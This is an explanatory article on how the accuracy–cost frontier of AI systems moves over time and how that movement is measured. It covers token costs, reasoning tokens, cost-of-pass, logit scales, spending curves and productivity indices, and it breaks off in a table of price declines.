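# How the accuracy–cost frontier of AI systems moves over time, and how the movement is measured

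## What is the accuracy–cost frontier, and how can it move?

The accuracy–cost frontier at a given date is the set of available AI systems that no other available system beats on both accuracy and cost. Accuracy is the share of tasks a system gets right on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or jobs with a set way of marking the answers. Cost is what a user pays to run the system on those tasks, excluding what the developer spent to build it.

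The frontier moves when a system comes on the market that can reach a score no earlier system could, or reach an existing score at a lower cost. Forecasters have reason to track these two changes separately. A company deciding when to automate a job mostly wants to know how fast a fixed standard of work gets cheaper, while a government worried about a dangerous capability also wants to know when it will first appear, at any price. Published estimates of how fast the frontier moves differ widely, partly because they measure different aspects of its movement.

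### What a task costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Companies that sell access to a model charge by the token. They quote a token price per million, lower for input (the text that goes into the model) and higher for output (the text that comes out). GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens at its release in 2023. By March 2026 OpenAI was charging $1.75 and $14 for GPT-5.2, and Google $0.50 and $3 for Gemini 3 Flash. These prices come from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, who write the cost of a query as:

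cost = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens)

A price list gives the price per token, but cost also depends on the number of tokens. That number varies a great deal from model to model, mainly because most current models "reason", meaning they generate a long stretch of working before the answer. Users often never see this working, but providers bill it as output. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost across runs with reasoning switched on.

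A model with a lower price per token can cost more to use. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which has a much lower token price, the same probability question from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Both got it right, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Including the visible answers, the outputs came to 1,023 and 12,335 tokens. At list prices, GPT-5.2's output cost about 1.4 cents and Gemini 3 Flash's cost about 3.7 cents, roughly two and a half times as much.

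The same reversal occurred across nine benchmarks, where Gemini 3 Flash cost $643 in total and GPT-5.2, which has the higher list price, cost $527. Chen and colleagues compared eight models pairwise on each benchmark, and the model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of the 252 comparisons. In a May 2026 revision with twelve tasks, they found such reversals in 32% of comparisons. When they recalculated the costs for the original nine benchmarks without charging for reasoning tokens, the average number of reversals per benchmark fell from 6.1 to 1.8, so the length of the reasoning accounts for most of the effect. In tasks where a model works through many steps, the number of steps explains part of the remainder.

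Small models are prone to this. On *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, the small Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens and got 21.5% right, while the far larger Qwen3.5-397B averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. The small model's tokens would have to cost less than a quarter as much for the two models to cost the same, and the small model would still be less accurate.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost, because tokens differ in price. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a job in many steps, processes much of the same text again at every step, and providers sell this repeated ("cached") input at a discount. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down a coding agent's spending at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. At low reasoning effort, output made up 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the cost.

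The usual measure is the *cost per task*, which is token prices multiplied by the tokens used on one task, whether or not the task succeeds. Dividing it by the probability of success gives the *cost-of-pass*, the expected cost of a correct answer. A system that charges $1 an attempt and succeeds 40% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $2.50. This assumes that the user can make repeated, independent attempts and recognise a correct answer, which is reasonable for code with a test suite but less so for legal advice.

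### Dominance

The accuracy–cost frontier, which economists would call a Pareto frontier, is the set of systems that no other system dominates. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as accurate and at least as cheap, and strictly better on one of the two. *ESCROW* (2026), a paper on maintaining AI agents for business workflows, writes each system as a pair o = (accuracy, −cost), where the minus sign makes higher values better for both. System *a* then dominates system *b* when o(a) ≥ o(b) in both components and o(a) ≠ o(b).

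In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) made an early case for judging AI agents by cost as well as accuracy. They re-ran several well-known agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and found that agents of nearly equal accuracy differed in cost by a factor of almost 100, a difference that a ranking by accuracy alone would not show. Retrying a model when its code failed the tests, with a little more randomness each time, was as accurate as the most elaborate agents.

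Dominance is harder to establish from real measurements than the definition suggests. In July 2026, Moon (*The Price of Thinking*, 2026) ran three commercial models at their default effort settings on the 30 problems of that year's AIME. GPT-5.6 Terra got 93.3% right at 2.3 cents a call, Claude Sonnet 5 got 91.3% at 7.0 cents, and Claude Fable 5 got 100% at 21.6 cents. On those numbers, Terra dominates Sonnet, and the frontier consists of Terra and Fable. But with only 30 problems, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 78% to 99% for Terra and from 81% to 99% for Sonnet. Terra was clearly cheaper, but these results can't establish whether it was also at least as accurate.

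Frontiers also tend to include few of the models tested. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on nine models across nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier of a given benchmark, and the most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine. The results also depended on whether the frontier was measured in dollars or tokens. Claude Opus 4.1, which has a very high token price, ran on eight benchmarks and was on the token frontier in three of them, but on the dollar frontier in only one. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. A price cut like that can move the dollar frontier without any new model, but it doesn't move the token frontier.

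### Points and curves

Most systems can occupy many points, each with its own score and cost, rather than the single point described so far. As *Exstill* (2026) describes, providers now sell reasoning effort as a setting, and a higher setting uses more reasoning tokens. On a coding benchmark run by Z.ai, its developer, GLM-5.3 scores 31.4% with about 50,000 output tokens per task and 34.5% with about 75,000. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger gain for a small Qwen model, which scored 53.0% with reasoning off and 77.1% with reasoning on, using four and a half times as many tokens.

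A system's *spending curve* is its score as a function of the money or tokens it may use. In a 2026 note on capability metrics, METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, writes this curve as s(x) and reads it in both directions. The value s(x) is the score the system reaches with spending x, and the inverse gives the least spending needed to reach a given score. Across all systems on the market at a given date, the highest score at a given level of spending is the *score at fixed spending*, and the least spending that reaches a given score is the *cost at a fixed score*. The complete frontier would be the upper edge of all the systems' spending curves plotted together.

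Nobody has that complete frontier. Published charts show scattered measured points, often one per system and at most a few. In Epoch AI's table of accuracy against running time (a stand-in for cost, with models up to May 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet has four rows for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Without reasoning it scored 66%. With a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens it scored 77% and ran nearly nine times as long. Budgets of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens took longer still, but the score stayed at 77%. The four points suggest a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, but an unmeasured setting between the first two could reach 75% in much less time than the 16,000-token budget took. A frontier drawn through points like these may therefore overstate the cost of the scores in between.

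The *ceiling* of the frontier is the score that the best system approaches as spending grows. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, allowed models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, ten to a thousand times the usual budgets. On some of them, including the research-level mathematics of FrontierMath, scores kept improving well past the point where testers normally stop. When the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is only a lower bound on the ceiling. The ceiling can therefore be higher than the *record score*, the highest score anyone has measured so far at any cost. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, objects to single benchmark numbers because they don't show how much computation the agent could use before it had to stop.

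Spending more doesn't always improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons on their leaderboard. In those cases, the model's cheaper setting dominated its more expensive one.

One number could describe all progress if each spending curve kept its shape and moved towards lower cost, as it would if every new generation did exactly what the last one did for, say, a third of the money. METR doubts that it works this way and suspects that new models make the most difference at high spending, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), loosely fits this picture. It reports that the curves shift upwards over time and the largest useful token budget grows,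 while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. If the curves change shape, the amount of progress measured depends on where along them it is measured.

### One movement, four readings

Suppose three systems are on sale in year 1. Two more go on sale in year 2, and the original three remain available at the same prices.

| System | Available from | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | year 1 | 40% | $1 |
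| B | year 1 | 60% | $10 |
| C | year 1 | 55% | $20 |
| D | year 2 | 60% | $2 |
| E | year 2 | 80% | $40 |

In year 1, the frontier is A and B, because B dominates C. In year 2, D dominates B, and the frontier is A, D and E. How much progress was there?

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a 60% score | $10 | $2 | falls fivefold |
| Best score within $10 | 60% | 60% | none |
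| Record score | 60% | 80% | up 20 points |
| Cost of the record | $10 | $40 | rises fourfold |

All four describe the same movement. It would be correct to report either that AI became five times cheaper or that it became four times more expensive. A buyer with $10 to spend per task could get no better score than before, but could now get that same score for $2.

The same movement can be measured in other ways. The cost of a 40% score didn't change, because no system reached that score for less than A. The best score available for $2 or less rose from 40% to 60%. The cost of an 80% score has no rate of decline, because no system in year 1 reached 80% at any price. A series that tracks the cost of a fixed score can begin only once some system has reached that score, so it doesn't measure the score first becoming available. Formally separating the movement into a higher top score and a lower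 cost requires further methods, described next.

How the frontier is drawn can also change a reading. Kapoor and colleagues join the points with straight lines in both of their papers, arguing that a user can randomly send some tasks to one system and the rest to another. Someone in year 2 who sends 79% of tasks to D and 21% to E pays about $10 a task on average and scores about 64%. The reading "best score within $10" then shows a gain of four points, where the table shows none. This mixing is legitimate if the budget is an average, but it doesn't help someone who can't spend more than $10 on any single task.

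### Rates on a logarithmic scale

Researchers work with the logarithm of cost because costs change by factors rather than fixed amounts. On this scale, every halving is a step of the same size, so a fall from $10 to $5 counts the same as a fall from 10 cents to 5 cents. They state speeds as the change in that logarithm per year.

If cost declines at a yearly rate r, measured in natural logarithms, e^(−r) of the original cost remains after a year. A rate of 0.51 leaves e^(−0.51) ≈ 0.60 of the original cost, a fall of about 40%, not 51%. A tenfold fall in a year is a rate of ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

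| Rate of decline per year (natural log) | Cost divided by | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.7 | 40% |
| 0.69 | 2 | 50% |
| 1.10 | 3 | 67% |
| 1.61 | 5 | 80% |
| 2.30 | 10 | 90% |
| 4.61 | 100 | 99% |

Percentages make large cost reductions hard to compare. "90% cheaper" and "99% cheaper" sound similar but differ by a factor of ten. Log rates make the difference clear, and they can be added. A halving followed by a fivefold fall is 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30, a tenfold fall. Log rates also make it easy to compare periods of different length. If a cost falls fivefold in eighteen months, the yearly rate is 1.61 ÷ 1.5 = 1.07, or a factor of 2.9 a year. Dividing the factor of five by 1.5 would wrongly give 3.3. The halving time is 0.69 divided by the yearly rate, which is about sixteen months at a rate of 0.51 and under four months at 2.30. Some authors use base-10 logarithms and report orders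 of magnitude, so a tenfold fall counts as 1. Multiplying their rates by 2.30 converts them to natural-log rates.

Charts of spending curves normally have a logarithmic cost axis too, which makes them easy to misread. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses OpenAI's charts introducing its reasoning model o1, where accuracy seems to climb steadily as computation increases. Each step to the right on such a chart multiplies the spending. If every ten points of accuracy require ten times the money, the line is straight and looks encouraging, but going from 50% to 80% costs a thousand times as much.

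### Scores and the logit

Scores need a different treatment because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. In the invented example, the record rose from 60% to 80% in a year. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in year 3 and 120%, which is impossible, in year 4. Progress in percentage points has to slow down well before then, even if the systems improve as fast as before, because fewer tasks remain that they fail.

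The common remedy is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. Equal steps on it multiply the odds by equal factors. Going from 40% to 60% multiplies the odds by 2.25, and so does going from 80% to 90%, so on this scale a 10-point gain near the top counts as much as a 20-point gain in the middle. The record in the example goes from odds of 1.5 to 4. Repeating that step gives 91% in year 3 and 97% in year 4, both of which are possible scores.

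Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, use both scales in one equation to estimate how fast a fixed score gets cheaper:

ln(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

Here t is time in years, and β₂ is the log rate at which cost changes when the score stays the same. A β₂ of −0.51 would mean that cost falls by 40% a year. They justify the logit partly by the bounds on scores and partly by earlier findings. Earlier work had found that scores rise with the logarithm of the computation spent on answering, as long as they aren't close to a limit, and follow an S-shaped curve in the computation spent on training. From this they plausibly infer that an S-curve should also fit scores against the logarithm of price.

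The logit also has drawbacks. It treats 0 as the lowest score, but guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options earns 25%. It is undefined at exactly 0 or 1, so Fable's perfect result on Moon's 30 problems has no logit. Close to those limits, it magnifies the effect of luck. On a 30-question test, one more right answer moves the logit by 0.13 in the middle of the range (from 15 to 16) and by 0.73 near the top (from 28 to 29).

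The logit also doesn't measure how much a score is worth to a user. METR points out that the last five points before perfect reliability can be worth far more than five points gained between 40% and 50%. It mentions counting "nines" instead, using −log₁₀(1 − p), so that 90% is one, 99% is two, and each further nine means a tenfold cut in errors. Plain percentage points may be a better guide for a user who has to check every answer anyway.

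## How can the movement be split into a higher ceiling and a lower cost?

Splitting the frontier's movement requires an assumption about the shape of the curve relating score to spending. Under the simplest assumption, a higher score at the same cost and a lower cost for the same score are the same improvement, so there is nothing to split. If the curve has a ceiling that can rise, there are two movements, but a rising ceiling also lowers the measured cost of reaching a given score.

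### A curve that only slides

Suppose the spending curve is a straight line when the score is on the logit scale and spending is on a log scale, and that it improves at a steady rate:

logit(score) = a + b · ln(cost) + c · t

Here a sets the starting level, b is the return to spending, and c is the improvement per year. Someone who spends the same amount every year gains c a year on the logit scale. Someone who wants the same score every year can solve for the cost:

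ln(cost) = (logit(score) − a − c · t) / b

The log cost falls by c/b a year. Anyone who knows b can convert one rate into the other, so the two readings carry the same information.

Suppose b is 0.5, c is 1, and a score of 50% costs $10 today. In a year, $10 will buy a score of 73%, and a score of 50% will cost $1.35, a 7.4-fold fall. If b were 0.25, so that extra spending helped half as much, the same rise in score would correspond to a 55-fold fall in cost. When extra spending barely raises scores on a benchmark, even a modest gain corresponds to a very large fall in cost, because the older system would have needed a far larger budget to reach the same score.

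The conversion is exact for a curve, but real systems scatter around one, so the estimate depends on which variable the regression predicts. Gundlach and colleagues ran it in both directions on the same 53 price observations for GPQA Diamond, from April 2024 to November 2025. When the regression predicts cost, the cost of a fixed score falls 5.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5). When it predicts the score, c is 0.68 and b is 0.57. Here b appears to be the gain per tenfold rise in price, because the two sets of results agree only on that reading. On that basis, c/b implies a 16-fold fall a year. On mock AIME problems, the two directions give falls of about 12-fold and 29-fold.

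The gap arises because scatter flattens the estimated slope of whichever variable is on the right-hand side of the regression. With cost on the right, b is too small, and dividing by it exaggerates the fall in cost. Putting the score on the right understates the fall. The true rate plausibly lies between the two estimates, but the choice of which variable goes on the right can alone change the answer threefold.

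This model also has no ceiling, so at every date any score below 100% can be reached at a finite cost, though that cost may be prohibitive.

### A curve whose ceiling rises

A curve with a ceiling can take this form:

score = K · x / (x + h)

Here x is spending per task, K is the ceiling, and h is the spending per task at which a system scores half the ceiling. Reaching a score s costs h · s / (K − s) per task, and no finite amount of spending reaches a score of K or higher.

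Let the ceiling K be 60% and h be $10 in year 1. The table shows two possible second years, one in which K rises to 90% and h stays at $10, and one in which K stays at 60% and h falls to $4.

| Score | Cost in year 1 | Cost if the ceiling rises to 90% | Cost if h falls to $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5.00 | $2.86 | $2.00 |
| 40% | $20.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| 50% | $50.00 | $12.50 | $20.00 |
| 55% | $110.00 | $15.71 | $44.00 |
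| 80% | none | $80.00 | none |

Even with h unchanged, the higher ceiling lowers the cost of every score below the old ceiling of 60%. It divides the cost of a score s by (new K − s) / (old K − s), which is 1.75 for a score of 20%, 4 for 50% and 7 for 55%, and grows without limit as s approaches 60%. The reduction is largest near the old ceiling because the old curve was nearly flat there, so an extra point of accuracy cost a great deal. The fall in h, by contrast, divides every cost by 2.5 and leaves a score of 80% unobtainable.

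An analyst who followed only the 40% score would see its cost fall from $20 to $8 in both cases and couldn't tell them apart. Following several scores helps. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A rising ceiling would produce this pattern, but so could the other causes they suggest, such as heavier use of distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) among the more capable models.

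A higher ceiling and a lower cost are especially hard to tell apart in tests with low spending per task. When spending x is far below h, the score is roughly x · K/h, so only the ratio of K to h matters. Raising the ceiling K by half, from 60% to 90%, lifts the score at $1 a task from 5.5% to 8.2%, while cutting h by a third instead lifts it to 7.8%. At $100 a task, the higher ceiling would give a score of 82% and the lower h would give 56%.

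Even good data can fit more than one curve. Suppose testers in year 1 try budgets of $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50 and get scores of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, exactly as the ceiling formula predicts. A straight line on the logit scale also fits those five results to within 3.5 points, well inside the sampling error of a 100-question benchmark. Extending that line to a score of 80% gives a cost of about $310.

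When a system then scores 80% for $80, an analyst who trusts the line will report that the price of that score fell about fourfold, while one who trusts the ceiling formula will report that the score was unattainable at any price the year before. A test at $300 in year 1 could have shown which was right, because the line predicts a score of about 80% at that price and the ceiling formula predicts 58%.

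### What the common metrics pick up

METR's note on capability metrics reviews ways to reduce a spending curve to one number. Most evaluations report the score at fixed spending. METR considers this sufficient for most purposes if the curve flattens at a low budget, but otherwise the result depends on the budget. In the example, the higher ceiling raises the score by 50% at every budget, while the fall in h more than doubles the score at $1 a task but adds only three points at $100. Some testers deliberately keep budgets low because with more money the best models would all score close to 100% and nobody could rank them.

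The cost at a fixed score is a complete summary of ability only if the whole curve moves towards lower cost without changing shape, which METR doubts it does. Written out, the condition is:

new score at x = old score at λx, with the same λ for every x

A fall in h from $10 to $4 meets this condition, with λ = 2.5, but a higher ceiling never does. An analyst can easily check the condition given the costs of two well-separated scores at both dates. If one cost fell by a much larger factor than the other, a single efficiency figure doesn't describe the whole change.

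Other testers report the score at which the curve levels off, which comes closest to measuring K. That score has no definite value if the curve keeps rising. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat when, over the last doubling of tokens, the score rises at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. To meet that rule on the invented year-1 curve, testers would have to spend nearly $2,000 a task, about 40 times the cost of a 50% score.

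METR's note also covers the returns to spending, meaning the slope of the curve. The natural unit is points per tenfold increase in spending if the score rises in a straight line against log spending, and the elasticity, the percentage change in the score for a 1% change in spending, if it follows a power law. On the invented curve the elasticity is h / (x + h), which changes with h but does not depend on K. At $10 a task it is therefore 0.5 both before and after the ceiling rises. The plateau score depends on K but not on h, so reporting both metrics would separate the two movements if the real curve has this shape.

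A buyer may prefer a measure that weighs the value of success against its cost, which METR calls an expenditure-adjusted score. Suppose a solved task is worth $100. On the year-1 curve, the best budget is about $14.50 a task, and the buyer gains $21 on average. Raising the ceiling increases the best budget to $20 and the gain to $40, while lowering h reduces the best budget to $11.50 but still increases the gain to $33.

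METR's remaining metrics compare the agent's curve with a human's. One is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person given the same amount. Another is the ratio of human to agent cost at a chosen score. As in the comparison with an older model, this ratio is the same at every score only if the two curves differ by a constant factor in cost.

### Splitting the gains task by task

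Analysts can avoid assuming a curve by looking at individual tasks. McFadyen and colleagues did this for successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI on six benchmarks, running each model several times on every task. They divided the gains into reach (the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent attempts), efficiency (the number of output tokens it needs to solve such a task) and reliability (how often it succeeds on a task within its reach).

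Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks and greater reliability on five. Both gains were largest on the harder tasks in FrontierMath, TerminalBench (a test of command-line work) and the hacking exercises. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Most of the progress therefore came from solving new tasks and solving old ones more consistently.

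This is fairly good evidence that the change is something other than a sliding curve. The efficiency figures cover only the tasks each model solves. Newer models solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens, so the comparison could hide real savings. McFadyen and colleagues repeated the comparison on tasks every model could solve and found much the same pattern. But they counted tokens, so their results wouldn't show a cut in token prices.

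An improvement in reliability can count as a lower cost or a higher ceiling, depending on the user. Suppose each attempt costs $1, and a model that used to solve a task in two attempts out of five now solves it in four. A user who can recognise a correct answer and retry sees the cost-of-pass fall from $2.50 to $1.25, while a user who gets only one attempt sees the score rise from 40% to 80%.

### What production economics offers

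Economists had worked on a similar problem for decades before language models. In 1957, Michael Farrell showed how to measure a business against the best practice in its industry. *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement* (Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell, 2004) describes how he divided cost efficiency into technical efficiency (not wasting resources) and allocative efficiency (choosing the right mix of resources given their prices). For a language model, using more tokens than necessary would be technically inefficient, and using expensive tokens where cheap ones would do would be allocatively inefficient.

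*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to language models. It treats a correct answer as the product and defines the frontier cost of a problem as the lowest cost-of-pass among the available models. This cost would be infinite for a problem that no model can solve, so the paper also includes a human expert as a producer, at the expert's usual fee.

Including a human expert as an option lets a cost series begin before any model can do the task, but it also makes a new capability look like a price cut. On the 2024 AIME, a buyer choosing between GPT-4o and an expert for each problem would pay $14.01 a problem on average, while a buyer choosing between o3-mini and an expert would pay $2.03. The difference combines savings on problems that GPT-4o could not solve with savings on problems that it could already solve at a higher price.

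Data envelopment analysis is the usual way to draw a frontier without assuming a formula for it. It stretches a boundary around the best producers in the data and rates every other producer by its distance from that boundary. The Malmquist index uses these distances to compare one producer in two years. Write D₁(x, y) for the producer's output y as a share of the most that anyone could get from inputs x in year 1, and D₂(x, y) for the same share in year 2. Productivity change is then the product of two terms:

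catching up = D₂(x₂, y₂) / D₁(x₁, y₁)

frontier movement = √[ D₁(x₁, y₁)/D₂(x₁, y₁) × D₁(x₂, y₂)/D₂(x₂, y₂) ]

The square root averages the frontier's movement at the producer's old position and at its new one. Suppose a company's agent costs $10 a task in both years and its score goes from 30% to 60%, while the best score available for $10 goes from 60% to 80%. The agent's score was 50% of the best available and is now 75%, so the agent caught up by a factor of 1.5. The frontier moved by a factor of 1.33. Multiplying the two factors gives 2, which is how much the agent's score grew.

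The best-known application is to whole countries. Fare, Grosskopf and colleagues (1994), in *Productivity Growth, Technical Progress, and Efficiency Change in Industrialized Countries*, applied the index to 17 OECD economies from 1979 to 1988. American productivity grew slightly faster than average, entirely because the frontier moved. Japan's productivity grew fastest, and almost half of that growth came from catching up to the frontier.

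The index doesn't separate a higher ceiling from a lower cost, because both are movements of the frontier and so both are included in the second term. *Biased Technical Change and the Malmquist Productivity Index*, by Färe, Grifell-Tatjé and colleagues, is a later refinement that comes closer. It starts from data on Spanish savings banks in which the frontiers of different years crossed. It divides the frontier's movement into its size at one year's mix of inputs and outputs and a "bias" term, which has no effect when the frontier moved in the same proportion at the other year's mix.

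Applied to a spending curve, the same idea gives different results depending on whether the movement is measured by score or by cost. In the example, a higher ceiling multiplies the score by 1.5 at every budget, so the movement is even by score, but it is very uneven by cost. A fall in h does the reverse and is even by cost but uneven by score. Färe and colleagues note that the distances measured in the two directions are reciprocals of each other only under constant returns to scale, where doubling the inputs doubles the output. Accuracy doesn't double when spending does, which is why getting better and getting cheaper are different movements.

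Assuming constant returns can give odd results. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) applied data envelopment analysis to 318 models on sale in March 2026, with token price as the input and a quality score from 0 to 100 as the output. Only two models were on the frontier, both from Liquid and both priced at $0.01 per million tokens. With one input and one output, assuming constant returns leaves only the models with the highest ratio of quality to price on the frontier. A model that scores 20 at one cent then counts as equally efficient as a model that scores 80 at four cents, even though combining four weak answers doesn't produce a strong one.

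The same problem affects Du's Malmquist figures, which show the frontier moving by a factor of 4.1 between the first and last quarters of 2024 and not at all over the following year. An expensive model that sets a new record can't move a frontier of this kind, so the lack of movement doesn't show whether the ceiling rose. The figures also use token price as the input rather than cost per task.

Economists can drop the assumption of constant returns, and Krüger (2020), in *Long-run productivity trends*, calls variable returns generally the more realistic choice. But this makes the index less simple because, as Färe and colleagues explain, it can stand in for output per unit of input only under constant returns.

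### The scale for accuracy

The size of a rise in the ceiling depends on the scale used for scores, but the cost of reaching a fixed score does not. A system that gets 90% right costs the same whether its score is written as 90%, a logit of 2.2 or one "nine". A ceiling that rises from 60% to 90% gains 30 points and cuts errors fourfold. If it then rises to 99%, it gains only 9 points but cuts errors tenfold. Near the top of a benchmark, an analyst who uses percentage points may conclude that only costs are still improving, while one who counts errors sees progress in both scores and costs.

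Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out what this does to comparisons between rich and poor developers. They imagine one developer whose spending on training grows exponentially and another whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, so the computation each can effectively use grows by a factor of b a year for the rich developer and a smaller factor of a for the poor one. For a performance measure P and a common starting level C₀, they ask whether the gap closes in the end:

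P(bᵗ · C₀) − P(aᵗ · C₀) → 0 as t grows

A measure is called "meek" if the gap between two developers on it eventually shrinks toward zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every measure with an upper limit, such as benchmark accuracy, is meek, because both developers eventually approach that limit. Under some mild conditions on its growth, a measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which is extremely slow. The number of orders of magnitude by which errors have fallen is mighty, since it rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation.

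In a hypothetical example, two developers start at 90% accuracy. The rich one cuts its error rate tenfold every two years, and the one with a fixed budget does so every four years. After four years, the rich developer has reached 99.9% accuracy and the other has reached 99%.

| Year | Growing budget | Fixed budget | Gap in points | Gap in orders of magnitude of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
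| 2 | 99% | 96.8% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.9 | 1 |
| 8 | 99.999% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 2 |

The last two columns differ only in scale, yet the gap in points widens and then closes, while the gap in errors widens at a constant rate.

Fogelson and colleagues extend the argument to money spent on running a model. When a system makes k attempts at a problem and a checker picks out any correct answer, the share of problems solved often follows log(share) ≈ −A · k^(−B), with A and B positive. The share approaches 100%, so extra attempts eventually add almost nothing in percentage points. But close to 100% the error rate is about A / k^B, so every tenfold increase in attempts cuts errors by the same factor, and roughly halves them if B is 0.3. Whether spending appears to reach a ceiling therefore depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or as proportional cuts in the error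 rate.

That holds only if errors can keep falling. Fogelson and colleagues' derivation for training leaves out any part of the error that more computation can't remove. For example, if 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answers in the key, a model that answers every question correctly still scores only 95%.

The right scale depends on the use. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who work with coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so a better model makes little difference once accuracy is near 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest job the agent can finish with tolerable reliability. If a job consists of independent steps that must all succeed, an agent with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps, and an agent with a 0.1% error rate has an even chance of finishing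 one of about 693. This improvement gives the first engineer a gain of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy on each step and lets the second hand over jobs ten times as long.

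## How fast does the cost of reaching a fixed score fall?

Two recent studies suggest that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 5.3 for graduate-level science and 11.7 for contest mathematics between April 2024 and November 2025. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates an average factor of 13 across five benchmarks since 2023. An earlier Epoch AI study of token prices found factors from 9 to 900. Within each study, the speed varies widely with the benchmark and the score.

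### The threshold method

The simplest way to measure the fall is to choose a score and find the lowest price at which anyone could buy it at each date. The analyst goes through the models in order of release and keeps a model only if it reaches the chosen score and costs less than every earlier model that reached it. This leaves a descending series of prices. The analyst then fits a straight line to their logarithms:

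ln(price) = a − r · t

Here t is time in years, and the price falls by a factor of e^r a year.

Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) used this method in the earlier Epoch study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. One of their series tracks the price of matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond. Prices are averages per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token, so GPT-4's list prices of $30 for input and $60 for output average $37.50.

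| Model | Released | Score | Price | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

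The line falls 40-fold a year. Prices fell 312-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. The line is steeper because it starts above GPT-4's price and ends below Phi-4's. Neither rate describes any stretch of the series well. Claude 3 Haiku came out a week after Mistral Large at a twelfth of the price. Gemini 1.5 Flash followed two months later at a quarter of Haiku's price, and over the next seven months the price fell by one cent.

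Claude 3 Haiku qualified with exactly the required 33%. In Epoch's own tests, GPQA Diamond scores have a standard error of about 3 points. Epoch compared 33 of its results with those of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, and the two differed by 2.9 points on average. Chance can therefore determine whether a cheap model near the threshold enters the series. The threshold is also uncertain, because Cottier and colleagues had no direct result for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and assumed that it scored the same as the June version.

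The method does not adjust for how far a model exceeds the threshold. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50%, but its $15 price counts as the price of a 33% score because nobody yet sold a weaker, cheaper model that reached 33%. When a company releases such a model, the recorded price drops, even if the company could have built it a year earlier.

A rate calculated from the first price to the last also leaves out the time after the last price cut. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the price of matching GPT-4 reached $0.10 in July 2024, and no cheaper model appeared in the data before they ended in February 2025. The price fell 78-fold a year between the first price and the last, but only 23-fold a year if the seven months without a cut are included. An analyst could avoid this problem by recording the lowest available price every month, even when it hadn't changed.

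### Token prices up to early 2025

Cottier and colleagues applied the method to six benchmarks. They used the score of each record-breaking model as a threshold and reported only series with at least four prices. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. Of the rates below, the one for GPQA Diamond at GPT-4's level is the figure they published, and the rest come from the fitted prices in their data.

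| Score to match | Benchmark | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 68% | MMLU (general knowledge) | 9-fold |
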